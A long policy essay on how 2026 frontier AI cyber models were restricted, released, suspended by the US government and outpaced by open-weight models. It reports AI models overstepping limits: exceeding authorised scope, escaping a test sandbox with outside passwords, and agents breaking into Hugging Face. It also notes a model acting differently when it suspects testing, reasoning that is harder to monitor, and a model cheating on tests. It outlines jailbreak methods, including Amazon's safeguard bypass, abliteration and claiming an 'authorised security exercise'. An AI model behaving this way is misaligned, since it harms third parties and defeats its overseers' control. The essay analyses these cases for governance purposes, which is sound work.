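OpenAI sold Astra, which it rated Critical, to the public but kept GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it rated only High, for approved specialists. The rating describes what a model could do without safeguards, whereas the release depends on what the safeguards let users do. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version of Astra helps with defensive tasks but doesn't offer all of the model's cyber functions. It refuses advanced requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber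 is less capable but answers nearly all of them.

This arrangement depends heavily on refusals. OpenAI says Astra resists jailbreaks substantially better than its predecessor. It also says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, so someone who defeated Astra's safeguards would still not have OpenAI's best hacking model. That protection is limited, because Astra is itself rated Critical. Anthropic's paired releases lack it, because Fable and Mythos are the same model.

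### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The other restrictions in this section are mostly meant to prevent people from misusing models. Vetting users does little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions. An honest security company could ask such a model to test one network and find that it had attacked another. The developer has to change or confine the model to address that danger, and until then it makes sense to withhold the whole model, including its harmless functions.

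Campus Technology reports that OpenAI found the newer GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says that the company trained its November model to stay within the scope that researchers set. According to the Vanguard USA, OpenAI also tested the model in a simulation of the Hugging Face incident.

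Anthropic has measured similar behaviour. It gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and they could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Vetted customers had been using Mythos 5, the model with the highest rate.

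The latest figure may be too favourable, because Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK institute tested the underlying model before its release, as did METR and a company called Frontier Design.

### Gemini 4 Argon and the position in November

Google announced its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and limited initial access to it, according to Business Today and 9to5Google. Comparisons that Anthropic published in November used a different Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which may mean that Argon was still hard for outsiders to test. The same comparisons used GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's general-purpose model and did not include GPT-6.1.

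| Model | Latest reported access | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2, successor to Mythos Preview | Organisations approved for security or life-sciences work | 25 November |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Public; Opus models answer flagged requests on cybersecurity and biology | 21 November |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers, with all approved ones to follow | 5 November |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, successor to GPT-5.5-Cyber | All Daybreak Red customers | 5 November |
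| GPT-6 Astra | Public, without advanced cyber functions | September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release shelved | 28 September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted first access | 30 September |

Anthropic has gone furthest towards public release. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, but within nine weeks of its announcement anyone could buy access to a comparable model for less than half the price, although Anthropic blocked some of its functions.

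### Harmless requests that the safeguards block

Anthropic said in June that its safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions. A biologist would encounter the classifiers constantly, because Anthropic had set them to catch most requests about biology and chemistry, while someone using the model to write contracts might never notice them. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers sometimes blocked harmless requests and said it had accepted this in order to release the model sooner.

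After the US government ordered Fable 5 suspended over a reported way to bypass its safeguards, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier. The company says the method gave access only to routine defensive work, and that every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the episode mostly shows how broad Anthropic's restrictions already were, and the stricter classifier blocks something attackers could already get from other models.

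By November the false alarms had apparently become less common. Help Net Security reports that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, including drops of about 60 per cent in cybersecurity and 40 per cent in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks doesn't prove that, because blocks would also fall if the classifiers let more dangerous requests through.

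Some security researchers have a similar complaint about OpenAI, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch. They say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with their guardrails removed. The 2 per cent figure supports this complaint for advanced work, but it doesn't show how often Daybreak Blue refuses ordinary defensive requests, which would matter to more people.

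### Unauthorised users and approved users who lost access

In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission since its release and still had access. One member was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its outside vendors.

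The incident shows that a list of approved customers only partly controls who can reach the model. Contractors, cloud companies and the staff of every member organisation may also have access, and their number grows with each expansion. If, hypothetically, each of 50 organisations had a 1 per cent chance of a serious lapse in a year, the chance of at least one lapse would be about 39 per cent. With 200 organisations it would be about 87 per cent. This growing risk explains why Anthropic set security requirements for new members, and why a restriction that depends on many organisations is unlikely to hold perfectly for long.

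Approved users can also lose access through no fault of their own. The government's suspension covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, so it cut off defenders whom Anthropic had already vetted. Anthropic later announced that, with the government's approval, it had restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations. By then, Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries. A water company that relies on such a model to check its software has to plan for losing it at short notice.

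### Flaws that the partners found and fixed

A head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix their software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May, checking, reporting and fixing the ten thousand or more serious flaws found by then took longer than finding them.

ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* reports that the model identified 6,202 apparent flaws of high or critical severity in more than 1,000 open-source projects, which Anthropic scanned separately. Further checks had confirmed 1,726 as real, of which 1,094 were as severe as the model had judged. Some of the other 4,476 may also be real, since each one has to wait for someone to check it.

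According to company figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects as of 22 May and knew of 97 that had been repaired, or 6 per cent. At the average rate since the April announcement, repairing the rest would take almost two years, though this estimate is probably too pessimistic because many of the reports must have been recent. But volunteers maintain much of this software, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs.

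It isn't clear how much of the benefit required a restricted model. CyberScoop reports that people using Claude Security, which then ran on the public Opus 4.8, had repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This doesn't mean that Opus 4.8 was the better tool, because companies can repair their own code without waiting for a volunteer, and the flaws may have been easier. But it does suggest that many organisations were short of time and staff rather than access to the strongest model.

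OpenAI's partners and researchers have had comparable results. OpenAI says it used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified the 81 as high severity, so an outside party has checked that part of the claim. The Vanguard USA, relaying CyberScoop, says that the owners had patched all the flaws, but The Indian Express says that Mozilla had begun to release fixes and that OpenAI had sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

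Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, quoted by Help Net Security, said that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler flaws in Firefox, but that Mythos 5.2 still found roughly twice as many as Mythos 5.1. Firefox has paid engineers who can act on these findings. For open-source projects that don't, faster discovery mainly adds to the queue of flaws awaiting repair. In a joint report described by CyberScoop, three security organisations expect attackers to exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them in the near term.

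## Government orders, laws and treaty proposals

Developers mostly decided for themselves who could use the strongest models of 2026. The main exception came in June, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models three days after their release.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people open accounts with an email address, that anyone can disguise their location with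 a VPN, and that nothing in the directive stopped an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner.

The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, who said the method made a cyber weapon operable. According to Sacks, the government used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method essentially amounted to asking the model to read and fix some code, and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence.

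Anthropic later found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, which supports its side of the argument, but it ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result.

Many security specialists also objected. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, led an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories within two days, and SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* later counted more than 100. The letter argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it, and that these models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The second argument weakens the first, because defenders who lost Fable 5 could have switched to another model nearly as good.

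On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. By then Anthropic's stricter classifier blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised to give government evaluators earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing for joint research.

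The dispute arose partly because there was no agreed way to judge how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a scale with four criteria: how much capability the method adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first two. It would probably score high on ease of use, since it needed little more than a plain request. The scale could therefore help structure a similar dispute but not settle it, because people would still have to decide how to weight the criteria.

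### Whether using a model is an export

According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of US export controls to regulate a specific frontier model. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The department can send such a letter without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. It had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

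The order depended on a rule about "deemed exports", under which a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of the weights would probably count, but someone who uses a model through a chat window or an API receives only its answers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that access to the model is a release under the export rules. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not enough to count as a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could answer that a user may copy a model's abilities by distillation, but the rules already exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source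 code from it. It would be odd to treat the possibility of laborious copying as decisive only for models.

Rozenshtein suggests another basis for the order. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which may include hacking software, so some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. This theory would better justify blocking dangerous answers than blocking every answer to every foreigner. The letter, as Bloomberg published it, also named the models, not their answers. It cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a small group of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country.

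In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. Existing law probably did not clearly cover such use, since the House saw a need for the bill. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

Even if the order was lawful, export control is an unreliable way to stop a release. The order applied to foreigners, and Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreign users. A developer that had verified its customers' nationality could have kept selling the model to Americans, and its American staff could have kept using it for AI research.

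### Voluntary reviews and a voluntary accord

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a less strict process. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) tells several agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

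The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. This provision creates no new power but does not remove any existing one, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. The June letter therefore did not breach the order's text, though it was inconsistent with the order's stated approach. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions together amount to a de facto licensing system.

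Some evidence supports this view. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In the same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, while warning that such oversight should not become the long-term default. OpenAI may have been free to refuse, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's model off the market, which would make any company hesitate.

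In September the administration again relied on the companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a one-page accord on 29 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), its main commitments include monitoring models during training and deployment, preventing them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, and keeping an internal team to check that these controls work. The companies also agreed to outside audits and board oversight.

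Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* Trump ruled out federal regulation, which some industry leaders had asked for. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law can't stop a release unless Congress enacts something like it.

The government has since taken a firmer tone about the agent break-ins. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a task force on AI policy that Trump announced on 4 October. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says that developers are responsible if their products hack websites, and that the government told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. The task force is considering mandatory incident reports and has 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to make recommendations.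 Incident reports would help the government respond to a harmful model, but only after it had caused harm.

Anthropic objected to the June directive, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written days earlier that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds its risks unacceptable. He also called for protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein explains that this protection matters because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, the defence secretary celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control comparable models from other companies. A law with published criteria would give courts a standard for reviewing the government's decision, though it would not remove political pressure.

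### Powers in Europe and New York

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that disobeys can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As an alternative to removing a model, the Commission can accept a developer's promises and make them binding.

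This power is more orderly than the one the US government used in June, but it applies only to the European market. The Commission could not stop an American company from training the same model, selling it in the United States or using it for research there.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons of mass destruction. After negotiations with the governor, the ban was dropped from the final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. That version requires developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report safety incidents, much as California's law does. The state can fine a company that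 violates these requirements, but the act does not let it block a release because a model is too dangerous.

| Measure | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Yes for foreigners, and in practice for everyone if the developer can't check nationality; legality disputed |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No; developers may decline the review |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No; voluntary |
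| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU |
| New York's RAISE Act | No; requires disclosure and incident reports |

### Objections under American law

Congress or a state could still pass a stronger law, and companies or researchers would probably challenge it in court. *Governing AI R&D*, a 2025 legal analysis, considers challenges based on the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. It concludes that effective restrictions on AI research and release are possible if lawmakers draft them with these challenges in mind.

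The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, which can include publishing software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption programs, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court also recognised that code makes computers do things, and the government may regulate that function if the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden speech much more than necessary. A law that targets speech because of its subject or message generally faces a stricter test, under which the government must show a compelling interest and choose the least restrictive effective means.

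Tegmark's prohibitions would probably fare differently from one another under these tests. A rule against connecting certain computers to a network regulates equipment, whatever anyone uses it to say. A ban on training a model on code singles out text by its subject, which gives a challenger a better argument, though the government could reply that the ban concerns what the trained model can do. Restricting a public API would fall between the two, since the API is a commercial service but many customers use it to obtain information. A ban on publishing research would be hardest to defend, because it directly stops scientists from communicating their ideas.

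Administrative law limits what an agency can do without clear permission from Congress. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret laws themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading merely because the wording is ambiguous. Under the Court's major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authority for decisions of great economic and political importance. An agency that tried to license all frontier models under an old statute would be vulnerable on both grounds. Congress could largely meet these objections by passing a law that states which models the agency may stop and what it must show first. The export-control statute is unusual because it exempts many decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging agencies, but a court can still consider whether the government exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

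The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to follow due process and give people equal protection of the laws. A developer might argue that a phrase such as "unreasonable risk" is too vague to satisfy due process, or that a state denies equal protection by arbitrarily singling out large companies. The second argument would probably fail, because courts usually uphold economic regulation that has a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. States can avoid vagueness more easily by using a number, such as a limit on the amount of computing used for training.

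### A proposed international limit on training

A national law would not bind developers in other countries. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, therefore drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the training of more powerful models while preserving most existing uses of AI.

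The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and ban further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token of text. The 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on 550 billion tokens therefore took about 2.3 × 10²² operations each, which the agreement would allow under supervision. It would ban a training run as large as GPT-4's, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

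To enforce these limits, countries would register their AI chips and gather them in monitored facilities. The rule would apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Inspectors would track chip production and sales and check what the registered chips were doing. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, so a hidden cluster of 16 would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could do it in a month, but it would need more than a megawatt of electricity and millions of dollars' worth of registered chips, both of which inspectors could look for.

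The limit would become less effective if researchers found ways to train equally good models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, after five years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what 3.2 × 10²⁵ achieve today, which is more than GPT-4 took. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, including work on more efficient training methods. This ban is much harder to police than the limit, because a researcher can develop an idea on paper and test it on a few chips. Inspectors would have to rely heavily on interviews, whistle-blowers and intelligence services. The ban would also stop much harmless work, since a method for training dangerous models with less computing usually works for useful ones too.

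The draft's authors concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### What an inspector could observe

Inspectors can count chips without knowing what a model has learned, but to enforce a ban on teaching programming, they would have to check the training data or the finished model. A developer could show them a dataset with no programming material and train on a different one. A test can prove that a model can program, but a low score doesn't prove that it can't, because the developer may have trained it to refuse or give bad answers.

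Inspectors with access to the weights could do better by fine-tuning a copy of the model on code and measuring how fast it improves. In experiments by Shilov and colleagues, a model that had unlearned biology recovered it about seven times as fast as a model trained on strictly filtered data learned it. Very fast improvement would therefore suggest that the model had the skill all along. But inspectors would need reference models of a similar size to know what counts as fast, and nobody has published such measurements for programming in a large model.

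The developer could also pass an honest inspection and restore the skill the next day. The longest fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens and, by the rule above, took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is about 1/800 of the level at which the proposed agreement would begin monitoring, and a single H100 could finish the attack in about nine hours. This means a limit on computing can't stop people from adding a skill to a model of this size that they already have, though it can stop them from training a large new one.

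The second prohibition is easier to inspect if it requires an air gap, because an inspector can look for cables and radio equipment. OpenAI's offline training would be harder to verify, because it depends on software settings that can change in seconds. An inspector who visited once could confirm only that the settings were right that day. Continuous traffic records, such as those from the tapped wires proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, would give better evidence, provided that inspectors had found every wire.

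A ban on public APIs is the easiest of the three to check from outside. A company that sells access to anyone has to advertise it, publish instructions and accept payment, so an inspector can open an account and send a request. If the company serves only approved customers, the inspector can ask for the list and try to join it under a false name. Neither method shows how the developer's own staff use the model. Inspectors would need access to the company's internal records to prevent it from using the model to build a successor, much as they would to enforce the research ban.

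## How long a restriction lasts and who bears its cost

Limiting who may use a model prevents misuse only until people can get an equally capable model without the limit. That model could come from a competitor with weaker safeguards, from a thief, or from a developer that publishes its weights. Publication has the most lasting effect because nobody can undo it. Leaving a skill out of a model likewise prevents misuse only until people can get a model from another developer that left the skill in.

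Confinement remains effective after competitors catch up. OpenAI's offline training will still make it harder for OpenAI's agents to attack a company like Hugging Face, although it does nothing about competitors' agents.

### How far open-weight models are behind

Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months. This method is lenient towards open models, because Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. The lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model to have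 the higher score outright.

Epoch thinks the gap between open and closed models may be larger than public benchmarks suggest. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder towards the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It notes, however, that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models and so exaggerate the gap.

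AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts the open models' lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those of early and mid-2025. It is less confident in the network result because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model may also stall on a network because it fails to follow a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

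Other estimates vary more widely. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) has published several. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports CAISI's September figure for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October figure for it.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
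|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, September, as Kumari reports | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 come from different sets of tests and differ by two or three months, which gives some idea of the uncertainty. CAISI's comparison included American models available only to vetted users.

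AISI had warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3 came close on at least one test, in which Anthropic measured how often each model could turn flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into complete attacks. According to Kumari, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, so on this test the restriction lasted less than five months. Anthropic has a reason to stress what GLM-5.3 can do, because it wants governments to test strong open models, but the result also shows how soon its own restriction lost much of its effect.

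Newer restricted models are further ahead of GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at identifying flaws but completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. Irregular, the company that built the tests in which Claude reached real systems, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* adds that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

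Safeguards in an open-weight model do little to prolong the restriction. Anthropic modified GLM-5.3 with "abliteration", a technique that weakens a model's tendency to refuse. On two of three sets of harmful requests, refusals fell from over 90 per cent to about 3 per cent on one and 2 per cent on the other, while the model's general scientific ability stayed broadly the same. Other people published modified versions within days of the model's launch. Many attackers wouldn't need a modified version, because the original model helped 64 per cent of the time when told that an attack was an authorised security exercise.

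### The time defenders have

The lag gives people who defend computer systems time to prepare. If an open-weight model matches a restricted one after L months, and defenders who have the restricted model need d months to find and repair the flaws it can exploit, their margin is L − d months.

When L = 4, two illustrative values of d give opposite results. If d = 3, the margin is 1, so defenders finish a month before attackers can download a comparable model. If d = 6, the margin is −2, so attackers have two months in which some flaws are still open. But if L = 7, the top of AISI's range, defenders with d = 6 would also finish a month early. The uncertainty in the lag is therefore large enough to change whether defenders finish first.

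The head start is still useful when the margin is negative. If the slower defenders repair flaws at a steady rate, they will have repaired two-thirds of them by the end of the fourth month, and they can repair the most dangerous ones first.

Repair times vary widely. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, after getting Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. The open-source projects that Anthropic had contacted by late May, many of them run by volunteers, had fixed only 6 per cent of the flaws it reported.

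Users also have to install the repaired version. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update slowly. But Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can see what a repair changed. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. So d has to include the time until users update, and publishing a repair can help attackers in the meantime.

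The formula also assumes that every defender starts on the day the restricted model appears. The organisations that joined Project Glasswing on 2 June started eight weeks after the first members, so with a lag of four months they had only about two months left. A defender that has to wait for the open model starts at the same time as the attackers, so its margin is −d.

If someone stole the weights, the lag L could shrink to weeks without anyone outside the developer knowing. No lag is long enough for systems that never get repaired because the manufacturer has closed or nobody is responsible for them. Developers also keep releasing models that find flaws earlier models missed, so defenders have to repeat the work.

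### The arms race argument

A company that restricts its model immediately loses sales and slows its own research. A competitor that doesn't can offer the same capability without the restriction and take its customers. On this argument, the danger depends on the least careful developer, so a company that holds back alone falls behind without making anyone much safer. If it was also the most careful company, it loses influence over how others develop AI.

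The strength of the argument depends on what a company gains by racing. In an example with invented numbers, two equally strong developers can each keep or drop their restrictions. If either drops them, each company loses 3 units from the expected harm. A company that drops them alone also takes 2 units of business from the other. The table shows the result for one company.

| | The other keeps its restrictions | The other drops them |
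|---|---|---|
| It keeps its own | 0 | −5 |
| It drops its own | −1 | −3 |

Here each company does best by copying the other, so both would keep their restrictions if each were confident that the other would. If a company that dropped its restrictions alone gained 4 units of business instead of 2, it would end up at +1, which is better than 0. Each company would then do better by dropping its restrictions whatever the other did, even though both would be better off if both kept them. The companies would need someone to enforce restraint, whereas in the first case they only need good evidence of each other's restraint.

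One reply to the arms race argument is that a leader can set a norm that competitors follow. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 partly supports this. The company held back the weights for two weeks on safety grounds, gave selected partners early access, and used language that echoed Project Glasswing. An AI governance researcher told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai followed the norm, but its two-week delay gave defenders very little extra time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's limits were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register for their strongest hacking functions.

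Another reply, with better evidence, is that a short delay can matter. Mozilla did more than a year's normal security work in a month. A company can also pause without losing its position. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and still began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. A leader that slows down may also slow the companies that copy its models by distillation, though nobody has shown how much they depend on copying.

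How long a restriction lasts depends largely on who the nearest competitor is. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and in AISI's tests the two models completed the simulated attack on a company network equally often. An American developer that slowed down alone could therefore lose its lead to another within weeks. If the American developers slowed down together, open-weight developers would probably need several months to catch up, judging by the measured lags. Such coordination might need the government's help, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products.

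In September 2026 some of these companies called for coordination. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. ANI reports that Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, September 2026). Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

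The support from competitors is weak evidence that companies would accept restraint if others did too, because an endorsement commits a company to nothing and a company that is behind benefits when the leaders slow down. OpenAI's second training pause, later that month, followed the escape of one of its own models. By 9 November both OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models. The essay did not stop these releases, though it may have affected the companies' plans in ways outsiders can't see.

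The Trump administration has declined to enforce a slower pace. The president promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026), and the accord he signed with the companies the same day is voluntary. Voluntary promises will probably fail if a company gains as much from racing while the others hold back as it does in the second example. If the gain is smaller, credible evidence of restraint might be enough, and companies could provide it without a law.

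The government's review also seems to leave out the developers most likely to undo a restriction. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* says the White House's voluntary framework reportedly does not cover open-source models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the administration appeared to be considering regulating them. A domestic rule could restrict American companies that host or publish these models, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China.

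The arms race argument is therefore strong against one company withholding a capability permanently. It is weaker against a delay of a few months that defenders use well, and a company can hardly use it to justify leaving its own agents unconfined, since the company is responsible for what they do.

### Defenders outside the chosen group

The companies that got Mythos Preview first were mostly large. Z.ai argues that advanced defensive tools should also be available to smaller security teams and open-source maintainers, rather than controlled by a few closed developers. Z.ai has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but Hugging Face's experience supports it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the safeguards on American frontier models blocked the company's attempts to investigate, according to Axios, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead.

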